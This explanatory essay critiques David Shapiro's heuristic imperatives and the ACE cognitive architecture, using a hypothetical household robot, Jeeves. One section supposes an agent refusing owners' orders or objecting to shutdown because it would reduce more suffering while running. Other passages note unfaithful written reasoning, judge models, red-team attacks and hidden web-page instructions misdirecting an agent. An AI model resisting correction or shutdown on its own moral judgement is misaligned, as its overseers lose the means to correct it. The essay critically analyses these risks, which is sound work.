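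One reason for ranking universal principles above human rights is the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to applying universal principles. But a theory about how people's reasoning develops doesn't establish that a machine should set aside a right whenever it judges that a principle requires it. The other reason is that humanity depends on nature, and Shapiro and colleagues think that putting human needs first sets people against nature. This is a better argument for including animals in the constitution than for ranking human rights second.

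### Jeeves and the order of the texts

Jeeves is an imagined household robot built on ACE. Its constitution contains the imperatives, principles from the Universal Declaration and a mission to serve its owners obediently and "Place their interests above all else." Shapiro and colleagues write that Jeeves would politely decline an order from its owners that contradicted the imperatives, and explain why. The imperatives therefore outrank the owners' interests, but the mission doesn't state this exception. A builder would need to add it, or put the ranking into the prompt, because a model given only the mission could reasonably put the owners first.

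If the owners told Jeeves to poison a neighbor's barking dog, the answer would be easy, but deciding whether to set mouse traps in the kitchen is harder. The traps hurt the mice, but leaving the mice alone could make the family ill, so the first imperative supports both choices. The Universal Declaration protects only the family, but it ranks below the imperative. Jeeves might suggest traps that catch mice alive, which would avoid the conflict but leave open how much weight to give a mouse's suffering.

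The imperatives can also conflict. Suppose the owners tell Jeeves to keep a grandmother's diagnosis from her, and she asks about it. An honest answer would increase her understanding and perhaps her suffering. If a model rated the gain in understanding at 3 and the added suffering at 2, Jeeves would tell her if the two counted equally and stay silent if suffering counted double. These numbers are invented, and the imperatives provide no unit for measuring either side, so weighting them equally does little to resolve the conflict. If the imperatives tied, Jeeves might turn to its mission and obey the owners, or to the Universal Declaration, which includes a right to receive information. The design doesn't specify whether these lower texts can break a tie.

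Shapiro sees this tension as a strength, because each purpose corrects the others. According to the GATO Framework, an AI system should balance the three as people balance their various needs. But people strike different balances, and two copies of Jeeves running on different models might too.

The design also needs a threshold for refusal. The money for a new sofa could relieve more suffering elsewhere in the universe, so if Jeeves applied its purposes strictly, it would object to most of what its owners buy. Shapiro describes the purposes as gentle nudges, which suggests a less strict reading, but a nudge would also be a weak basis for refusing a harmful order.

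### Vague terms and fallible judges

In *What is a heuristic imperative?*, one participant objects that the key terms are undefined and that any politician could endorse "reduce suffering" and do nothing. The other replies that ChatGPT-4 understands the terms with more nuance than either of them does. Shapiro's book further argues that suffering and prosperity differ between people and species, so a fixed definition would fit some of them badly. *Constitutional AI Alignment* helps make sense of both replies by treating the words of a constitution as pointers to concepts the model has already learned, so the constitution doesn't need to define them in full.

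That works well for ordinary cases. A model can recognize that a broken leg hurts without being given a definition. In disputed cases, such as how much the mice count, the constitution refers to a concept on which the training text contains conflicting views. A vaguer constitution leaves more of the moral decision to the model that interprets it.

This makes the quality of the judge important, and in ACE the judge is the same kind of model as the ones it judges. Shapiro and colleagues recommend that several models eventually judge together, to guard against bias and hidden goals in any one model. If three models each misjudged 10% of cases independently, a majority would be wrong in only 2.8%. If they all failed on the same cases, perhaps because they were trained on similar text, the majority would still be wrong in 10%. The models need to make different mistakes for this to help, so running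 one model three times would probably achieve little. A builder also needs a rule for split votes.

More judges would not necessarily help against adversarial examples, inputs that make a model misbehave even though it handles similar ones well. A commenter on *Use these three heuristic imperatives to solve alignment* calls the imperatives a reasonable starting point but "thoroughly insufficient", because even a perfect description of human values might not produce acceptable behavior in every unusual case. ACE's planned testing includes simulated attacks, which could find some of these failures, but rewording the imperatives would not be enough to fix them.

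### Values in the prompt and values in the model

Constitutional AI, a method that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses written principles mainly during training. A model criticizes and revises its own answers according to the principles, and further training favors the answers that a model judges to fit them better. This training shapes the model, so it doesn't have to read the principles each time it answers. Conflicts between principles still arise. *Constitutional AI Alignment* compares the model to a supreme court that must reconcile clashing rules in the spirit of the whole, and says a constitution can help by indicating which concepts take precedence. Shapiro's three purposes are equal, so they don't indicate which should take precedence.

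A constitution in the prompt is easier to inspect and change than values instilled by training. If Jeeves's owners discovered a bad rule, a builder could rewrite it, and the agent would use the new text in its next judgement. But anyone else with access could rewrite it too, whereas trained values are harder to remove. Shapiro's book raises the possibility of an agent whose first purpose is to increase one country's power or to ruin the life of someone's ex.

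Shapiro's own loop experiment suggests that training accounts for much of a model's ethical behavior. A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions settled on using its abilities to help others, even when it was given no goal. Under the same prompt, the version without that training became self-obsessed. Each version had only one such run, but the difference is a reason to test any constitution by running the same model with and without it.

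Shapiro partly combined the two approaches. He reports in *[VIDEO] Implementing Core Objective Functions for safe, benevolent, and trustworthy AGI* that he gave a model extra training on examples of the three purposes. The model's judgements then went into a chatbot's corpus. He calls the first dataset somewhat limited. He also expected NLCA's memories to eventually become training data, so that later models would absorb the purposes.

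Written judgements help people check an agent, but they are weaker evidence of its intentions than Shapiro claims in his book. Researchers have since found that a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer. If Jeeves recorded that it had refused an order because it wanted to prevent suffering, its owners could not be sure that this was the real reason.

### Who can correct the agent

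The imperatives could also lead an agent to resist the people it serves. In *[BOOK] Benevolent By Design is NOW AVAILABLE*, Shapiro argues that attempts to control machines by force will fail once they are smarter than people, so the machines must be trustworthy without control. He compares them to a dog that needs no leash. This is a good reason to want benevolent machines, but a mistake in their values would then be especially serious, because people would have no reliable way to correct it.

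Shapiro and colleagues claim that ACE improves corrigibility, the property of accepting correction, but the correction they describe is from the Aspirational Layer to the layers below it. None of the three imperatives requires the agent to accept correction from people. Even an agent with no fear of being switched off could object to shutdown because it reduces more suffering while running.

Jeeves only declines orders, a mild form of disobedience. A builder could make that limit explicit by adding a rule that the agent may refuse to help but may never prevent its owners from changing its constitution or switching it off. This rule would have to rank above the imperatives to hold. Anthropic made a similar choice in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, under which Claude should generally put not undermining human oversight above its broader ethical judgement.

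## What was built, what was tested and how others responded

Shapiro built a version of NLCA. He writes in his 2021 book that it ran as a chatbot and that he had implemented or demonstrated every component, though some still performed poorly. He released the book early partly to recruit people who could help with those components.

### The chatbot

Most of the book's evidence is sample text, some of it written by Shapiro himself. In one example, the system advises someone whose love interest is reluctant. Shapiro wrote the context, the corpus and the reply, so the example illustrates the format but provides no evidence about GPT-3. In another, a factory robot notices that a shelf may fall on a worker wearing hearing protection. GPT-3 wrote the robot's instructions, which were to tap the worker on the shoulder, mime a toppling shelf and, if that failed, carry the worker away. But the corpus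 Shapiro supplied already contained the decision to touch the worker first and move them if necessary, so GPT-3 added little except the mime.

GPT-3's results were mixed on questions that needed more reasoning. When Shapiro asked what questions to consider if the kitchen was on fire, it sensibly listed the fire extinguisher and calling 911 first, but it also listed the nearest hydrant and whether he was dressed for the weather. He also asked it to judge a proposal to protect jobs from AI through tax policy. GPT-3 rejected the proposal because people who lost their jobs would suffer, although the aim was to save those jobs. It then suggested investing in education for displaced workers. Shapiro concluded from this one example that NLCA can handle complex moral issues. The suggestion is reasonable, but it came from prompting GPT-3 directly, without the database or the inner loop, so it is better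 evidence about GPT-3 than about NLCA.

Shapiro's standard for AGI was that it should learn spontaneously and create valuable new work, but he reports no measurement of either ability. A machine that met this standard could write and test a computer game as well as play one. He argues that the number of inner-loop cycles per minute determines how fast NLCA thinks, but he gives no figure for the chatbot. A simple test would have been to run the chatbot with and without the inner loop for ten days, then ask both versions about projects that users had mentioned on the first day.

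Shapiro discussed the work on OpenAI's developer forum, where he announced the book's release as daveshapautomator (2021, *Coming Soon*) in a thread that had reached 63 posts. One reader, tristen0064 (2021, *Now Available*), asked why he was using the basic versions of two GPT-3 models instead of the versions trained to follow instructions. Running the same architecture on both versions would have helped show how much of the chatbot's behavior came from the design and how much from the model.

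The forum also had threads about RAVEN, the project behind the chatbot Raven. One, posted by June 2021, described it as an NLCA built on microservices, small programs that each do one job and exchange messages. The poster of another, from January 2023, claimed in its title that RAVEN had "demonstrated low level functional sentience". Shapiro and colleagues later used "functional sentience" to mean an agent's use of information about itself. If the poster meant the same, the claim is a modest one, because a chatbot that consulted a record of its own earlier replies might qualify.

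### What "tested in industry" covers

Shapiro and colleagues posted the ACE paper on 3 October 2023 and revised it on 1 November. In the abstract, they describe their implementation strategies as "tested and observed in industry", but near the end they acknowledge that nobody had yet implemented the full model. Both statements can be true, because the paper bases each layer on techniques that others had already used separately. But someone who read only the abstract could easily think that companies had tested ACE. Techniques that work separately can also fail when combined, for example if a planner's instructions are too vague for the software that moves a robot.

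The evidence from industry is hard to check. Shapiro and colleagues say they drew their principles from the approaches of successful developers, but they don't name the developers or explain how they judged success. They also describe much of the industry's progress as ad hoc experimentation, which makes it an odd source of best practices. They cite three works to show growing interest in using language models for humanlike reasoning, but two of these, NLCA and a 2022 architecture called MARAGI, are Shapiro's own.

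Shapiro and colleagues also report a systematic literature review, which uses fixed rules to decide which studies to include. Its value depends on other researchers being able to repeat the search, but the paper omits the search terms and the number of papers found or excluded. After the review, researchers drafted and criticized parts of the framework together, a process the paper calls participatory design. The paper does not give the number of participants or describe any change that resulted from their criticism. Participatory design usually involves a system's future users, and a family who might live with Jeeves would probably have raised different concerns from the researchers.

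### The validation plan

Shapiro and colleagues propose extensive tests but report no results from them. Builders would first test each layer separately, then all of them together. They would measure the agent's performance on Atari video games and in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms, by recording rewards, accuracy and how often it reached its goals. Red teams would try to make it violate its principles, and users would rate its transparency and trustworthiness. Builders would use formal verification to prove mathematically that the agent meets the most important safety requirements.

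Atari is a poor match for ACE. In the usual setup, an agent chooses a joystick action about 15 times a second, or 27,000 times in a half-hour game. Using a language model for each choice would be too expensive, so a builder would probably have ordinary code play the game while the upper layers set the strategy. The score would then depend mainly on that code. The games also contain few moral choices, so a high score would provide little evidence about the Aspirational Layer. AI2-THOR is more suitable, because a researcher could give a simulated Jeeves household tasks that conflict with its constitution.

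Formal verification could show that Task Prosecution never acts without a task from Cognitive Control. Proving that an agent reduces suffering would be much harder, because the proof would need an exact definition of suffering. Shapiro and colleagues distrust mathematically defined goals, yet their plan calls for formal versions of philosophical principles and mathematical proofs of alignment, which would face the same difficulty. User ratings don't require exact definitions, but they measure how trustworthy an agent seems, so a persuasive agent could score well while behaving badly.

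The most useful comparison would be between the six-layer agent and a single agent with the same model and constitution. If the single agent did something wrong in 10% of trials and the six-layer agent in 5%, a researcher would need about 430 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The researcher would also have to count completed tasks, because an agent that refused every request would do nothing wrong. Shapiro and colleagues propose comparing ACE with other approaches, but only after someone has built a working prototype.

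The framework's flexibility would make it harder to evaluate. For the Agent Model alone, the paper suggests options including probabilistic models, neural memory and programs that infer logical rules from observations. Two builders could follow the paper and produce very different agents, so if one agent failed, its builder could blame the chosen techniques rather than the framework.

### The open-source project

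Shapiro set up a public GitHub repository for ACE. Its README, *ACE Framework*, lists intended uses including a personal assistant that runs on a phone, a household robot and an "autonomous employee" that might handle customer service or join a team's Slack channel. According to *ACE_Framework*, an entry in SourcePulse's software directory, the project aimed to run agents entirely on local hardware with open-source software and to measure their abilities with tests and tasks. SourcePulse describes the work as exploratory and found no detailed installation instructions in the README.

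Another directory entry, MeshKore's *ACE_Framework* (2026), gives the project's last active date as 17 March 2024, five and a half months after Shapiro and colleagues first posted the paper. It lists 1,504 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. SourcePulse lists about 17,000 for SuperAGI and 55,000 for Microsoft's AutoGen, two other agent frameworks. Stars measure attention rather than use, but these counts suggest that ACE had a modest following.

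At least two independent programmers also tried to build the framework. One wrote iACEui, which has separate queues for control and data messages. Another, jayfalls, started ace_prototype, which the project's *ACE Framework Documentation* describes as an attempt at a fully local, open-source implementation. ace_prototype had 258 commits, or saved sets of changes, but no releases. That is considerable work, but a commit count doesn't measure whether the agent completes its tasks or follows its principles.

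A newer project, *ACEKit*, follows a 2025 method called Agentic Context Engineering and is unrelated to Shapiro's framework despite its name. It gives an agent a log of its actions and a "playbook" of short, reusable advice.

### A critic of NLCA's database

In November 2021, a member of the AI Dreams forum called frankinstien criticized Shapiro's book for lacking architectural detail and for using a relational database, which stores information in tables with fixed columns. The critic argued that such tables are too rigid for language. For instance, a recipe needs ingredients and cooking times, while a person needs a birthday and an employer. Storing both would require many linked tables, which would be slow to search.

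This objection mostly doesn't apply to NLCA. Its records all have the same eight fields, rather than separate fields for facts like "employer", so they fit easily into a fixed table.

Two of frankinstien's other points are stronger. NLCA records when a memory entered the database but has no field for how long an event lasted. Sally's eight hours on the couch appear only in the text, so the database cannot sort or filter events by duration. frankinstien also asked why a neural network should learn to add when it could use a calculator. Agents now routinely use calculators, and *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) already lists them among agents' tools. But frankinstien was promoting a rival design, Amanda, and conceded that its advantages were still theoretical.

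### LeCun's proposal and CoALA

Sumers and colleagues posted a framework called CoALA a month before the ACE paper. It describes a language-model agent in terms of its memory, the actions it can take and how it chooses among them. Working memory holds information about the current situation. Long-term memory stores past experiences, facts, and the agent's skills and code. Internal actions include retrieving memories, reasoning about them and recording new ones, while external actions affect the world.

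A CoALA agent controlling Bob from *The Sims 4* could choose a gift for his date by retrieving the memory that she disliked flowers, proposing chocolates and a book, scoring both and buying the better one. It could then record her reaction.

Shapiro and colleagues compare ACE with CoALA layer by layer, but their account differs from the original in several places.

| CoALA according to Shapiro and colleagues | CoALA in the original paper |
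| --- | --- |
| An "Actor" proposes and selects actions | A decision procedure does this, and no module is called the Actor |
| Philosophical ethics help to shape the agent's objectives | There is no ethics component |
| The agent relies on learned skills instead of a model of itself | Long-term memory can include knowledge about the agent |
| Decisions are reactive | The agent can compare and revise several plans before acting |
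| Planning and reasoning depend closely on embodiment | Reasoning is an internal action, separate from action in the world |

The "Actor" may have come from the other design in the comparison, Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal for autonomous machine intelligence, which has a module with that name. In LeCun's design, the Actor proposes a series of actions, a World Model predicts the results, and a cost module scores them. Shapiro and colleagues identify one part of the cost module, the Intrinsic Cost, as the closest equivalent of the Aspirational Layer, but note that it represents basic drives instead of ethical principles. LeCun keeps this part fixed so that learning cannot change those drives, much as Shapiro wanted a fixed constitution to prevent moral drift.

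LeCun's approach makes it easier to compare plans, since software can score a thousand of them and choose the one with the best score. ACE would need a language model to read and judge each plan. But a builder using LeCun's design would have to express values as a number, which Shapiro hoped to avoid by writing them in English.

CoALA has no separate layer for ethics, as Shapiro and colleagues say, but this matters less than they suggest because CoALA is largely a vocabulary for describing agents, including ones with a moral layer. In CoALA's terms, ACE's constitution could be part of long-term memory, and its moral judgement would be a form of reasoning.

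Sumers and colleagues recommend making agents safer by specifying which actions they can take and considering the worst that could happen. If Jeeves had no way to buy or handle poison, it could not poison the neighbor's dog even if its moral judgement failed. This protection is also limited, because Jeeves could still do harm with something it needs for its job, such as a kitchen knife.

### Comparison with later agents

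Stored memory is now common in agents. Sumers and colleagues describe one early example, the 2023 system Generative Agents, whose characters live in a simulated game world. It retrieves memories by recency, importance and relevance, and its characters periodically record reflections on their experiences. NLCA already scored memories by recency in 2021, and its dossiers served a similar purpose to the reflections. Shapiro's formula is weaker in that it leaves out importance. The similarities do not establish that Shapiro influenced the later system, since older architectures such as Soar had already stored past experiences for later use.

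Many agent systems also separate planning from execution, including the teams with a central coordinator that Kim and colleagues tested in 2025. ACE divides the work much further, with five layers above the one that acts. Written instructions are also common. Coding agents such as Claude Code read a plain-text file of instructions for each project. People can edit these files, as they can Shapiro's constitutions, but the files usually cover practical matters, such as how to run the project's tests.

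A separate moral layer has not become common. Developers mostly train values into the model that does the work, then use filters to screen requests and answers. A filter can block a harmful answer, but it doesn't set the agent's goals as the Aspirational Layer would. Cost may be one reason separate layers are uncommon, and capable models can also consider ethics while they plan.

A separate judge could still help if, for example, hidden instructions on a web page misdirected the model doing the work. A judge that had not read the page might detect that the agent had stopped pursuing its mission. In ACE, though, the misdirected model might also write the reports that the Aspirational Layer relies on.
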